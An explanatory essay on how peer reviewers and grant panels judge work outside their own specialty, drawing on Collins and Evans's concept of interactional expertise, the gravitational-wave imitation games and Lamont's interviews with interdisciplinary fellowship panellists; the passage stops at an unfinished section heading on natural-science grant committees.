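# How peer reviewers and grant panels judge work outside their own specialty

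## Peer review and the two kinds of expertise

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' papers for journals and proposals for funding agencies, which use these judgments to choose what to publish or fund. Much of this judging falls to people who could not have done the work themselves, because they trained in another specialty or have stopped doing research. Journals and funders have long worried about whether and how such people can judge well, and since about 2000 sociologists and philosophers have had a vocabulary for discussing the question.

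### How journals and funders reach a decision

When a paper arrives at a journal, an editor reads it first. Some editors are working scientists who edit part-time, and others are full-time professionals who have left research. The editor turns down many papers without asking any outside reviewer, which is called a desk rejection. For each remaining paper, the editor picks reviewers, usually two or three, from acquaintances, the paper's reference list, a database or the author's suggestions. Each reviewer reads the whole manuscript alone, writes a report and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The reviewers often disagree, and the editor decides after weighing their reports.

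A grant application more often goes to a committee. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, a staff scientist assembles a panel known as a study section, commonly of twenty or more researchers, and assigns each application to about three of them. These reviewers write critiques and preliminary scores before the meeting. The other members can read the application too, but with dozens on the agenda, few will have read it closely. They rely mostly on the critiques, a few minutes of spoken summary and the discussion that follows. Every member without a conflict of interest then gives a score, and all scores count equally in the average, regardless of how closely each member read the application. An advisory council reviews the results, and the director of the institute concerned decides what to fund.

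Peer reviewers seldom do the same work as the people they review. A narrow specialty has few people in it, and those best able to judge a proposal are often the applicant's collaborators or rivals. A panel of twenty also has to cover far more than twenty specialties. The sociologist Harry Collins of Cardiff University, who began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, found an example by accident. His paper *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) describes a test of eight technical questions about that field. One participant, an astronomer in the same department as some of the specialists, had attended their seminars and read papers in their field as a member of peer review committees. This astronomer scored highest of three departmental colleagues, but the three averaged only 19 points out of 32 when specialists marked the answers, compared with 27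 for gravitational-wave physicists.

### Contributory, interactional and referred expertise

The terms for this gap come from Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans, who started from a problem in their own work. A sociologist who studies a science begins knowing nothing about it and has to learn enough to talk to its practitioners. Collins had not studied physics beyond A-level, the British school-leaving examination, but according to Physics World, he noticed one day at lunch with gravitational-wave physicists that he was holding up his end of the conversation without difficulty. In 2002, Collins and Evans named the two kinds of expertise in *Third Wave of Science Studies*. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialty and add to it. They initially defined interactional expertise as enough knowledge "to interact interestingly with participants" and to carry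 out a sociological analysis of them.

The early definition of interactional expertise was loose, but it soon became stricter. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, placed it between knowledge that people can write down as propositions and physical skill. It came to mean fluency in the technical language of a specialty, acquired through long conversation with practitioners. On this account, reading is not enough because conversation conveys tacit knowledge that practitioners don't publish, such as which published results they no longer believe.

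Collins and Evans's 2015 restatement, *Expertise Revisited I*, traces the idea to a 1990s dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent because they had no bodies. Collins answered that a community needs bodies and practices to create its language (without tennis players there would be no tennis talk), but that an individual can learn the language without the practice. He still denied that computers could be intelligent, but because nobody could socialise them into a community. The 2015 paper calls the underlying idea the separation principle and adds a bold conjecture that in any test involving only language, a person who has learned only the language can in principle do as well as someone who also has the practice. Collins and Evans did not quite believe this themselves. In 2007 they began testing whether people who had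 been blind from an early age could pass as sighted, expecting to find where the conjecture failed, but they did not find it.

Referred expertise, also from the 2002 paper, covers people who run or judge work in one field on the strength of having practised another. The name comes from referred pain, in which a back injury causes pain in the leg. The director of a large physics project cannot do most of the project's science, but knows from experience what doing that sort of science demands. Collins and Evans warned that scientists who pronounce on fields distant from their own nearly always rely on simplified accounts produced after the event. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, later split the concept in two. Technical referred expertise carries a method or result from one field into another, and it works only if the person is also fluent in the new field. The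 other part is skill in interpreting what scientists say, which does not require understanding the new field's content. A practised manager knows that the champion of an approach will tend to call it simple and ready to use and to insist that every rival will fail, and knows roughly how much of this to discount.

### The claim that peer review depends on fluency

Collins and Evans maintain that peer review and the assessment of grant applications would be impossible if reviewers lacked interactional expertise. Specialists do not do one another's jobs, yet they coordinate their work in detail and judge one another's plans. Collins and Evans reason that because these specialists share a language but not a practice, their understanding must come through the language. According to a Physics World review of their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, they also point out that physicists are not running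 experiments when they referee papers or judge proposals, and argue that the physicists are not using mathematics either. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) had already described interactional expertise as the medium of communication in peer review and review committees.

"Impossible" is too strong. A committee can produce scores even when hardly any of its members understand the proposals, if they follow whoever knows the field or go by the applicant's reputation. The argument supports the narrower claim that reviewers from outside a specialty need to be fluent in it to judge its work soundly and on its content. Whether they do judge soundly is a question about real panels, but the best-known evidence that Collins and Evans offer for the power of fluency comes from a game.

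### The imitation game

In 1950, Alan Turing adapted a parlour game called the imitation game into a test for machines. Collins and Evans went back to testing people with it. A judge from some group puts written questions to a fellow member and to an outsider posing as one, then tries to tell from the answers which is which.

For the gravitational-wave version, a physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered. The organisers sent both sets of answers to nine other physicists in the field, who knew that one set was from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a United Press International report, gives his interpretation that outsiders, including peer reviewers and science journalists, can become expert in a subject they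 have never formally studied and cannot practise.

The conditions favoured Collins. He and Evans report that the organisers banned mathematical and algebraic questions, nobody asked personal questions such as who had supervised his doctorate, an editor removed obvious marks of style from the answers, and the judges had to attend to substance. Collins had also spent nearly ten years immersed in the field, and this immersion seems to have been what counted. Evans, who knew a good deal about the subject but had not lived among the physicists, took the same test and failed, as Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) recount in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*. The team's other experiments support the same conclusion. According to the summary in Cardiff University's *Publications*, colour-blind people can pass as colour-perceivers because they have heard colour talk all their lives, while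 people without perfect pitch cannot pass as having it because they seldom meet anyone who does.

With one impostor and nine judges, the game can show that a person like Collins is possible, but not that such people are common on review panels. It also tested whether Collins could produce good answers, not whether he could recognise them, which is what a reviewer has to do.

His rerun in 2015 comes closer to that. Nine people answered the eight new questions, and several sets of markers graded all 72 answers on a scale from 1 ("does not know") to 4 ("knows"), so each person's total could range from 8 to 32.

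| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by 2 social scientists familiar with his work | Marked by 2 physicists from other specialties | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 13 | 23 | 18 | 17 |
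| 2 social scientists familiar with his work | 17 | 11 | 20 | 18 | 19 |

The marks given by the two physicists from other specialties are the most relevant to peer review. They worked in theoretical optics and particle physics, at a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern, and they are the closest equivalent here to a referee from the same discipline but a different specialty. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19. The other gave every group between 17 and 19, which is close to marking at random. Collins, who has no physics degree, scored the specialists ten points above physicists from other specialties, a slightly wider gap than the specialists themselves gave. The sample is tiny, and Collins's own answers were among those he marked, though he says he recognised only two of them after four months. Still, in this trial, long exposure to conversation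 in the field helped a judge more than a career in another branch of physics.

The rerun also showed that his fluency had become out of date. By 2015 he was attending about one of the physicists' meetings a year. One question was about why a future detector should be built underground, and he thought the physicists had answered it wrongly. He was thinking of disturbances from shifting air masses, which even a shallow site would reduce. This had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but the field had since concluded that ripples in the ground were the serious problem and that avoiding them required a much deeper site. Anyone who keeps judging a field after they stop talking to the people in it, including a former practitioner, runs the same risk.

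### An argument about detector noise

An exchange from 2000, which Collins and Evans reprint in part, shows more clearly how high the standard is. Collins was arguing with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves with interferometers, which use laser light to compare the lengths of two long arms. After work on a prototype with 40-metre arms, LIGO was about to rely on machines with four-kilometre arms. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, believed the project did not yet understand the sources of noise well enough, and Collins was pressing Spero's case.

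Barish's reply looked decisive. The prototype could already sense a displacement of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, so its noise was as low as the large machines needed. Their arms were a hundred times longer, which would bring them to the design sensitivity of 10⁻²¹. He argued that there could be no unknown source of noise and that the remaining work was engineering.

At this point in the transcript, Collins stops and invites readers to work out what he should say next. He says those who cannot have less interactional expertise than he does, even if they feel they have followed the physics clearly so far. He asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, a technique that sends light back into the interferometer to increase its power. It had not. Collins then asked why the large machines needed power recycling if length alone would do. Barish said that longer arms need more light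 to reduce the noise that comes from light arriving as separate photons. Collins asked whether a new configuration could bring noise of its own, which the prototype's curve would not show. Barish said that of course it could, but that this would be "technical" noise, tedious to remove and no threat in principle. Collins countered that a previous director had seen unexpected noise appear every time the configuration changed.

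Few referees from a neighbouring field could sustain that. Even so, Collins thought that decisions in a science this esoteric should stay with the people at its core. He noted that Barish had to act on his judgement and answer for it, whereas nothing depended on Collins's own opinion. Peer reviewers differ from Collins in this respect, because their opinions have real consequences. Collins, Evans and Weinel describe reviewers and committee members as primarily interactional experts who still clearly contribute to the science, and they admit that they have not worked out where to draw the line between the two kinds of expertise.

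### Objections to the concept

Plaisance and Kennedy think the imitation game has come to define the idea it was supposed to test. Their counter-example is the American AIDS activists who learned the language of clinical research and persuaded scientists to change the rules of drug trials. The activists argued that for patients with a fatal disease and no treatment, withholding a drug until researchers had shown it to be safe could do more harm than prescribing it. They would probably have failed an imitation game because they criticised the medical establishment and did not talk like people with doctorates, but that difference made them useful. Plaisance and Kennedy would therefore return to the 2002 definition, which stresses interesting interaction, and they hold that people with interactional expertise alone can contribute to a science directly.

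In reply, Collins and Evans deny that they ever made passing the game a requirement; most of their results compare groups and don't certify individuals. They worry more that a definition could be so generous that anybody with strong views about a science could claim expertise in it. They want a minimum standard, and they illustrate it with a paper that the physicist Joseph Weber published in 1996, linking his much earlier and by then discredited gravitational-wave signals to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked people in the field about the paper and found that he was the only person who had read it. The specialists had dismissed it because they knew Weber's standing. To an outsider it looked like a candidate for a Nobel prize, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of the preprint server arXiv. On this view, a person with interactional expertise knows without being told which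 papers the field takes seriously.

Outsiders like the activists are useful in peer review because a reviewer who shares every assumption of a specialty will miss the faults that the whole specialty misses. But a reviewer who cannot tell Weber's paper from one that physicists still take seriously cannot usefully judge physics, even with a fresh perspective.

The philosopher Mads Goddiksen raises a different objection in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finding the distinction fruitful but inconsistent and needlessly vague. Goddiksen's more promising suggestion is that contributory experts are people whose contributions would earn authorship of a paper. Goddiksen also argues that people could, in principle, acquire a basic form of interactional expertise from the literature, with no contact with practitioners. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015) defend the Cardiff programme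 in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*. They welcome the authorship test, up to a point, but reject the claim that reading can be enough. They say readers can learn a vocabulary and solve textbook problems, but only immersion teaches which papers matter and which are out of date. The dispute matters for reviewers because most of them know neighbouring specialties through reading. The astronomer in the 2015 test had learned from seminars, committee papers and popular articles, and belonged to a group whose answers rated only a little above "unconvincing". That result favours Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, though three people are weak evidence.

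Other critics doubt that talk can ever be enough. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, accused Collins of misunderstanding the body's role in knowing and of putting activists, journalists and science administrators on the same level. More recently, Ribeiro and Lima argued that deep understanding has to rest on practice. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, respond that seeing the work done may speed up learning without changing what a person can eventually learn. They grant that people must pass through stages between the novice's halting talk and full fluency, and that a good classification of those stages would be useful. Nobody has supplied one, and a reviewer in *American Scientist* (2008) complained that *Rethinking Expertise* gives no idea of how much interactional expertise is enough, which an editor would want to know when choosing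 a referee.

The reviewer for Physics World doubted that many physicists do without mathematics, and so asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who replied that it was central to the work. The imitation game cannot settle this, because its rules excluded mathematics. When a paper depends on a derivation, somebody has to be able to follow it.

### Fluency that comes from practice next door

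The term "interactional expertise" is ambiguous in a way that matters more for peer review than any of these disputes. People who practise a specialty can also talk about it, so contributory experts have interactional expertise too. Collins acknowledged this in 2011 and introduced a separate term, special interactional expert, for someone who can talk fluently about a specialty but does not practise it. Sociologists and senior journalists are the standard examples, and research managers and some journal editors may also qualify. Most reviewers do not, because they are working scientists who do research close to the paper or proposal they are judging. Their fluency in discussing it may come from their own laboratory work.

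The astronomer's account of the 2015 test shows how the sources mix. The astronomer told Collins that the questions about noise and sensitivity made some sense because experimental astronomy also deals with both, which is an example of referred expertise. This expertise presumably helped with only some of the questions, and nobody could tell which ones from the score alone. Similarly, if a study section of working biologists picks good projects, that does not show that people can judge a science without practising any, because every member practises a related one. Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from judges who know the language of a science but do not practise any science, or from comparisons between reviewers whose own fields are more and less closely related to the work.

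### Four things a judgement can rest on

A reviewer's score can come from any of the following, and usually from more than one.

- Practice in the field. The reviewer has done work of this kind and knows from experience where it goes wrong. Practice in a neighbouring field counts in part, as referred expertise.
- Fluency in the field's talk. The reviewer could not do the work but can follow a technical argument about it, raise an objection that specialists have to answer, and tell live questions from dead ones.
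- Deference to someone else. The reviewer adopts the verdict of the person who knows the field best without being able to check it. The sociologist Michèle Lamont found that members of fellowship panels regard this as a rule of good conduct.
- Proxy signals. The reviewer goes by features that stand in for quality without being it, such as polished prose, the applicant's reputation or the name of a university.

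Specialists use proxy signals too. Collins, Evans and Weinel repeat a list of the grounds on which gravitational-wave scientists judged one another's experimental results, including the prestige of the university, the style of presentation and even nationality. Specialists can at least weigh such cues against years of acquaintance, as they did with Weber, while a reviewer from another field has little to weigh against the university's name.

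The four bases for judgment look alike on a score sheet. The differences show when someone raises an objection that is new to the reviewer, as Barish did with Collins. A reviewer who has practice or fluency can continue the argument. One who deferred to a colleague has to ask that colleague, and one who relied on a proxy signal has nothing to add.

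## Fellowship panels in the humanities and social sciences

Research fellowships pay scholars and graduate students to carry out projects, and the most prestigious American competitions in the humanities and social sciences take proposals from many disciplines. The professors who award the money also come from many disciplines, so most of the people voting on a proposal, and sometimes all of them, have never worked in its field. One English scholar admitted knowing more about the documents behind a past project than any possible judge, so reviewers could admire the argument but could hardly tell whether the scholar had misread the sources.

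The best-known account of these panels is *How Professors Think* (Lamont, 2009), by the Harvard sociologist Michèle Lamont, which draws on interviews and some observation of panels at work. Two papers she wrote with the sociologists Grégoire Mallard and Joshua Guetzkow give the evidence in more detail. *Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) focuses on how panellists cope with not knowing a field, and *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) on how they keep disagreements about method from disrupting the meeting.

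### Eighty-one interviews

The team studied twelve panels in five competitions over two successive years. The Social Science Research Council, the American Council of Learned Societies, the Woodrow Wilson National Fellowship Foundation, a society of fellows at a leading research university and a foundation that stayed anonymous ran one competition each. Of the 81 interviews, 66 were with 49 panellists, 17 of whom served in both years and were interviewed twice. The other 15 were with panel chairs and programme officers, the foundation staff who choose the panellists and look after the meetings. The panellists, all of whom were doing their own research, included 14 historians but only two philosophers, two economists and one natural scientist.

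The interviews lasted about ninety minutes and usually took place within days of the panel's decision. The interviewer, who had also served on such panels, asked people to describe the best and worst proposals, to explain how a highly ranked proposal had lost or a low-ranked one had won, and to contrast their own standards with their colleagues'.

Foundations keep their deliberations confidential, so the researchers could observe few panels directly and had only participants' accounts for most of them. The 2006 paper mentions two competitions, one observed three times and the other once, but excludes those data because the team could not get access to all the meetings. The 2009 paper reports three observed panels. The researchers mostly used their notes to ask panellists about arguments the panellists had made in the meetings, and they report that what they saw matched what panellists told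 them afterwards.

The study also covers only the last stage of each competition. Individual screeners had already rejected many proposals, so the panels were choosing among finalists, where a wrong choice is harder to spot and probably does less harm.

### Giving way to the person who knows

Every panellist formally has the same weight in the decision, but panellists described several unwritten rules, which Lamont and colleagues call customary rules. The simplest is to defer to expertise. A historian recalled telling a panel that he had worked on the period covered by one proposal and could therefore say whether it offered anything new. He thought this was why the applicant won. A panellist's authority on a topic depended on their discipline and research area, and on whether they spoke up to claim it.

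Another historian sometimes wanted to disagree with a colleague who specialised in Russia. Then the colleague, whom she respected as careful and extremely expert, would say that there were already eleven books on the subject in Russian and that the proposal was fairly banal. The historian would decide that this "must be true" and drop her objection.

The specialist's colleague had some basis for judging the objection. Any historian understands why a crowded topic needs a stronger justification, and that is a modest piece of referred expertise. But she could not carry on the argument. Eleven books do not make a twelfth banal if none of them used the applicant's sources or addressed the applicant's question. Someone fluent in Russian history, even without having worked in a Russian archive, could have pressed the specialist on that, much as Collins pressed the director of LIGO about power recycling.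 The specialist may well have been right, but her colleague had no way to check.

An anthropologist on one of the panels lacked even interactional expertise in philosophy, could not say whether philosophy proposals were good or bad, and always deferred to whoever had some expertise in the field. According to n+1's *Rate Your Professors*, a review of Lamont's book, a geographer called the philosophy proposals "absolutely unintelligible", an English scholar still didn't follow them after much explanation, and a foundation official asked one panel to judge the philosophers more leniently. Programme officers thought of philosophy as a "problem discipline", Lamont said in an interview quoted by Harry (2009) in *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. Lamont added that philosophers do not believe outsiders are qualified to judge their work, a view that the panellists'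 difficulties support.

Philosophy won few awards, even though a panel that cannot read philosophy should defer to the member who can. This is partly because few philosophers apply, but n+1 also suggests that philosophers fail to make a case for their work that persuades other disciplines, while historians, who agree on the value of careful archival work, do so easily. If so, deference is less automatic than the panellists made it sound, because people who cannot follow an argument still decide whose word to take.

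Panel members also defer to whole disciplines, a practice called disciplinary sovereignty, so they listen to the panel's historians when judging a history proposal. One historian had to explain research strategies that any other historian would have found obvious. The panel gave these explanations so much credit that the historian felt almost uncomfortable, thinking "I'm the only one here and I hope I'm doing this right". The historian in turn deferred to members from other fields on proposals in those fields.

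The listeners in this case were not using interactional expertise, but the historian may have been. No one can practise all of history, so when a lone historian speaks for the discipline on a proposal about a distant country or century, the judgment must come partly from practice in another area of history and partly from years of seminars and talk with colleagues who work on different things. It is impossible to tell from the interviews how much each contributes. Still, the kind of fluency that Collins and Evans have in mind is most likely to be found here on these panels. Errors would also go unnoticed here, because the rest of the panel treats a specialist in one period as a specialist in all of them.

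### Judging by the applicant's standards

Cognitive contextualization, judging a proposal by the standards of its own discipline, takes more knowledge than deferring does. One anthropologist gave a high rating to a political scientist's proposal that she called "very anthropological". She thought it included an enormous amount of fieldwork for a political scientist, although she would have marked an anthropologist down for proposing so little.

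To make that allowance, she had to know roughly how much fieldwork political scientists do. This is real knowledge of another discipline, but anyone with a few colleagues in political science can pick it up, and it is much less than she would need to follow a dispute in that discipline. The allowance is also odd, because a question that takes a year of fieldwork to answer takes a year whatever the applicant's department.

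Mallard and colleagues coded panellists' remarks about theory and method to find out what standards the panellists were applying. They sorted the remarks into four epistemological styles, which are sets of preferences about how scholars should build theories and whether and how they can prove them. The table gives the number of panellists who used each style at least once.

| Style | Good reasons for doing a project | Good method | Humanists (of 14) | Historians (of 14) | Social scientists (of 21) |
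|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructivist | Personal, political and social reasons count | Attention to detail and complexity | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Comprehensive | Intellectual reasons, informed by theory | Attention to detail and complexity | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Positivist | A theoretical puzzle to solve | Testing rival hypotheses with a formal model | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Utilitarian | A problem in the real world | Testing rival hypotheses with a formal model | 0 | 1 | 4 |

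A geographer with a constructivist style liked a proposal on Africa because it would convey the knowledge and situation of disadvantaged people, and linked this to a political commitment to diversity. The comprehensive style is named for Max Weber's idea of interpretive understanding, not for breadth. A historian who favoured it wanted theory kept in the background and disliked only one proposal, by a person who "really had nothing except the theory". A positivist political scientist looked for claims that evidence could disprove. A utilitarian historian compared the study of racism to the study of viruses, in which thousands of experiments may fail before the field as a whole finds a cure.

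Mallard and colleagues stress how diverse these preferences are and ask how panels avoid constant conflict. One reason may be that the panels were less divided than the four labels suggest. Thirty-eight of the 49 panellists used the comprehensive style, which was the most common in four of the five competitions. People who share a taste for detailed, theoretically informed work can agree on many proposals without adopting anyone else's standards.

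Thirty-one of the 49 panellists used a single style throughout, which is another reason to doubt that panellists contextualized as much as they said. If they had regularly switched to the standards of each applicant's discipline, more of them should have used several styles, although the interviews did not cover every proposal and may have missed some switching. Mallard and colleagues say that few panellists used several styles because people often kept quiet about proposals they did not feel competent to judge. A positivist political scientist, who thought historians and political scientists might as well come from different planets, said of the history proposals, "I tend to shut up". Keeping quiet is considerate, but panellists who do so are again deferring to someone else's judgment.

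Programme officers hoped for more than this. One wanted panellists who could tell a good proposal from a not so good one in both cultural studies and political science, which comes close to describing someone with interactional expertise in several fields. The interviews show that officers looked for such people, but contain much less evidence that they found them.

Mallard and colleagues present contextualization as a rival to translation, an idea in Collins and Evans's 2002 paper. A person who can translate takes on the style of another group and moves between its social world and others. As Mallard and colleagues read the theory, panels are fair when members translate their private standards into general ones that fit every proposal. Their panellists did not do this, and thought it fairer to apply different standards to different disciplines. This is good evidence that panels don't need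 common standards, but reviewers still need fluency, because a reviewer who cannot take on the style of political science cannot judge by its standards.

Methodological pluralism, by contrast, requires no knowledge of other fields. Panellists agree to treat one another's methods as equals during the meeting, and they resent anyone who doesn't. A geographer was angry that a political scientist, judging a proposal about how people use talk of sickness to mobilise protest, wanted to know how many people were actually sick. A historian complained that another historian asked every applicant for a hypothesis. The rule can protect a good proposal from a reviewer who doesn't understand its method, but it also stops reviewers who know a method well from objecting when a whole discipline uses it badly.

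### Three quarrels

Panellists and officers cited three disputes as breakdowns. These disputes are useful to study because people had to defend judgments that normally went unquestioned.

In one panel, a political theorist backed a philosophy proposal against an anthropologist, a historian and a scholar of Romance literatures, who found it too general. The theorist answered in terms his opponents favoured, praising the applicant's immersion in the literature and attention to complexity. But he came across as thinking his colleagues were out of their league, and one opponent admitted to being prejudiced against political theory. The programme officer had to call a vote, which was very unusual, and the theorist lost. He sat by himself at lunch until the officer came over to calm him down.

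One outspoken opponent told the interviewer that they always deferred to people with expertise in a field, but that this proposal was "stepping outside of his field and into mine". The wording is so close to the anthropologist's remark about being unable to judge philosophy that it probably comes from the same interview. If so, the anthropologist helped to defeat a philosophy proposal because it strayed into anthropology. Deference works only when panelists agree on which field a proposal belongs to, and they may not agree when the work is interdisciplinary.

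The second quarrel was over the word "measure" in a geographer's proposal. An economist (a political scientist, in the 2006 paper's version of what seems to be the same story) objected that the proposal promised to measure a change but contained no method for measuring anything. He said he was holding the applicant to her own standards. A historian thought she meant a qualitative assessment and considered the economist's objection an imposition. The panel had seven minutes and funded the proposal without reaching agreement. The historian believed it would have failed if he had not "thrown a fit".

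The economist was trying to do what contextualization requires, but the two men disagreed about what geographers mean by "measure" in a proposal like this one, and neither was a geographer. A specialist in that part of geography could have answered the question in a sentence. The panel had only the two men's guesses, and it settled the question according to which man was more upset.

In the third dispute, a political scientist called a proposal ideological, but colleagues saw political commitment as a strength. During a break, the chair asked two panellists who had not read the proposal to assess it. Both disliked it, and the historian who had been defending it gave in. This was the only one of the three panels that responded to a deadlock by getting a fresh reading.

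Writing about the book for a symposium in the journal *Sociologica*, Collins thought he recognised his own concept of interactional expertise, and suggested that members of interdisciplinary panels need it. Lamont (2010) was not sure. She replied in *Inside the Sausage Factory* that social scientists and humanists are all scholars and writers, and that they judge proposals by skills they have themselves mastered. She also warned that the concept would become less useful if it were applied to too many kinds of knowledge. Collins and Evans later shared this worry, as their call for a minimum standard shows.

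Lamont's reply fits part of what panellists do. An English professor can often tell whether an anthropologist has a clear question and has thought about how to answer it, because the professor also writes and argues for a living. But everyone on these panels could write and argue, and some still found philosophy unintelligible. Lamont can therefore be right about the skills panellists have, and Collins about what they need to judge a proposal's content.

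### Generosity, taste and trust

Panellists said they were kinder to proposals they could not judge. An English professor gave high marks to proposals that "just sounded exciting" in fields the professor knew nothing about, but another panellist immediately said the work was not original. A musicologist said that people looked hardest at work from their own field because they could evaluate its claims. One panel chair had concluded that the more Middle East specialists he had, the fewer Middle East proposals got through.

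Panellists' accounts do not all agree on whether reviewers are harder on work close to their own specialty. One panellist worked out his average scores and found that he had been harder on anthropology and history than on the social sciences. A historian complained of a colleague who would sponsor anything set in the Middle Ages, and panellists described two philosophers as very eager to see philosophy on the list of winners. A historian who was easier on distant disciplines than on American history called this "a luxury I can afford", since history always does well. Lamont and colleagues used the rankings that panellists submitted before the meetings to guide the interviews, but do not report whether outsiders gave higher scores. A later randomised experiment found that reviewers closer to the work gave lower scores, which makes the panellists' impression more credible.

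If it is correct, a high score from an outsider carries little information, because the reviewer may have missed the faults. A proposal's chances then depend on whether anyone on the panel can see its faults, and an applicant in an obscure field may be better off if nobody can.

Panellists who lacked expertise in a subject relied partly on personal taste. One who loved dance liked a proposal about dance. An anthropologist just back from watching songbirds supported one on songbirds, and an English scholar who had played tennis at a high level in school backed one on sport. (The papers alter some of these details to hide people's identities.) Another panellist opposed a proposal on Viagra and wondered aloud whether being a lesbian who was sick of hearing about the drug had affected her vote. Panellists spoke of these influences without embarrassment, but they generally described their judgments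 of proposals from their own disciplines as impersonal.

Lamont and colleagues explain the difference by what panellists regarded as corrupt. Favouring a proposal because it helps one's own students or discipline is self-interest, whereas favouring a proposal on songbirds because one likes songbirds seemed harmless because it helps nobody. Some panellists still tried to limit the role of taste. One English professor recommended giving up a personal preference whenever other people's arguments seemed sound, and a political scientist held that taste could decide whether a topic mattered but that judging a research design took expertise. Lamont and Guetzkow later wrote that their findings challenge the separation between cognitive and non-cognitive aspects of evaluation. That seems right as a description of panels, but losing because of a reviewer's taste is no better for an applicant than losing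 because of favouritism.

Panellists also relied on guesses about the applicant as proxy signals. In reviewing *How Professors Think* (2009), the Bryn Mawr Classical Review cited a sociologist who thought better of a good proposal from an institution strong in the field than of one from "some tiny little hole-in-the-wall college". A fellowship proposal is poor evidence of humility, but according to n+1, 41 percent of panellists speculated about applicants' moral qualities, most often hard work, followed by humility and authenticity.

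When panellists could not judge a proposal themselves, they had to decide which colleagues to trust. They trusted people who were hard on their own field, who volunteered that they knew an applicant's adviser, or who stayed out of a discussion in which they had a stake. One historian's favourite proposal quoted him at length, and he said nothing about it. One competition excluded panellists from the Ivy League, Chicago, Michigan and Berkeley to keep the main networks of patronage off the panel. Its chair remembered a panel roundly rejecting a student whom the funding agency's president had called the best he had taught in 25 years.

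Such behaviour is decent evidence of honesty but little evidence of whether a specialist is right. Lamont and colleagues could not tell whether people criticised their own discipline because they saw more faults in it or because it made them look fair, and suspected a mixture. A specialist who dismisses a proposal because it comes from a rival school looks as disinterested to an outsider as one who dismisses it because it is weak.

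### Whether the panels chose well

Almost every panellist believed that the panel had been fair and had found the best proposals. Lamont explains how they came to believe this, but she did not measure whether they were right. She describes herself as agnostic on the fairness of peer review as a whole and says she does not conclude that the system works. In her view, panellists produce excellence together, by persuading one another within rules the group accepts, rather than detecting it in a proposal.

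That view makes the question harder to frame, but some choices can be better than others even if there is no one true ranking. Researchers could have compared what the winners and the narrowly rejected applicants went on to publish, or given the same proposals to a second panel and counted how many winners the two had in common. The team did neither, and it did not interview applicants. The panelists it did interview had a reason to think well of the process. Lamont notes that many took their invitation to serve as a sign that they had a reputation for fairness, and hoped that serving would enhance it.

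Lamont also argues that the panellists' belief in fairness helps make the system fairer, because people who expect their colleagues to behave well behave well themselves. This is plausible for conduct such as declaring a conflict of interest, although even there n+1's reviewer found examples in the book of horse trading and strategic voting, and of one panel that ran out of time before awarding all its fellowships. But believing in fairness doesn't make up for missing knowledge, and an honest panel would still have funded the banal proposal about Russia if the one person who knew the Russian books had been absent.

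Reviewers of Lamont's book mostly complained that it relied on what professors say. n+1's reviewer, who works in English, thought the interviews captured rhetoric and missed practice. English scholars told Lamont that their discipline had no agreed standards, then mentioned that they always agreed with colleagues when grading students. If people misdescribe their own discipline, they may also misdescribe what they do on panels. They may know more about other fields than they admit, or follow the rules less often than they claim. A hostile review in Times Higher Education, *How Professors Think*, called for other kinds of evidence, such as the panellists' own books, academic obituaries and job references. Printculture's *Learn to Think Like a Professor in Two Hours or Less!* found something missing from the ethnographic standpoint and pointed out that awarding fellowships is hardly the main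 kind of thinking professors do. Medvetz (2013), in *Opening the Black Box of Intellectual Autonomy*, admired the book but considered its narrow empirical focus its chief limitation. He compared the panels with American think tanks, where peer review is almost entirely absent, and argued that the panels look unusually free to apply their own standards by comparison.

Lamont (2013), in *Revisiting How Professors Think across National and Occupational Contexts*, replied to Medvetz and to three scholars who had compared the book with their experience of evaluation in Spain. The reply mostly concerns whether the American rules would work elsewhere and does not address whether panels pick the best work. Lamont doubts the rules would work without American conditions, such as a very large research community spread over a large country. In a small community, it is hard to find a reviewer who is both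 qualified and disinterested. Valiente, one of the Spanish commentators, argued that cognitive contextualization could then do harm by making it harder to denounce an evaluator who openly favours friends. Lamont relays this point without disputing it. It also applies to deference, since a panel that will not question a specialist's verdict protects corrupt specialists as well as honest ones.

The reply also mentions a Spanish competition whose administrators asked panellists to rank applicants across all disciplines. Lamont calls this impossible, given the expertise it would take. The American panels also had to choose among historians, economists and philosophers, but their lists were shorter and their members came from several of those fields. Their rules made the task manageable by dividing it among the panellists, who each had to trust the others for most of it.

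Lamont and colleagues could not say whether panels drawn from one discipline behave in the same way. They thought that members of such a panel might argue more, because more of them could check a claim, or might defer to one another by subfield. Observers of science committees have described similar deference. A division of the US National Science Foundation had agreed to let Lamont's team study its disciplinary panels in the social and behavioural sciences, but the foundation's lawyers then invoked the Privacy Act and refused the researchers entry.

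## Grant committees in the natural sciences

Natural scientists agree more than humanities scholars do about what counts as evidence, which sometimes makes it easier for members of a science committee to check one another's judgments. But checking requires at least two members who know the field and have read the proposal, and some funders divide the work so that only one member meets both conditions.

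### Favour for friends and favour for ideas

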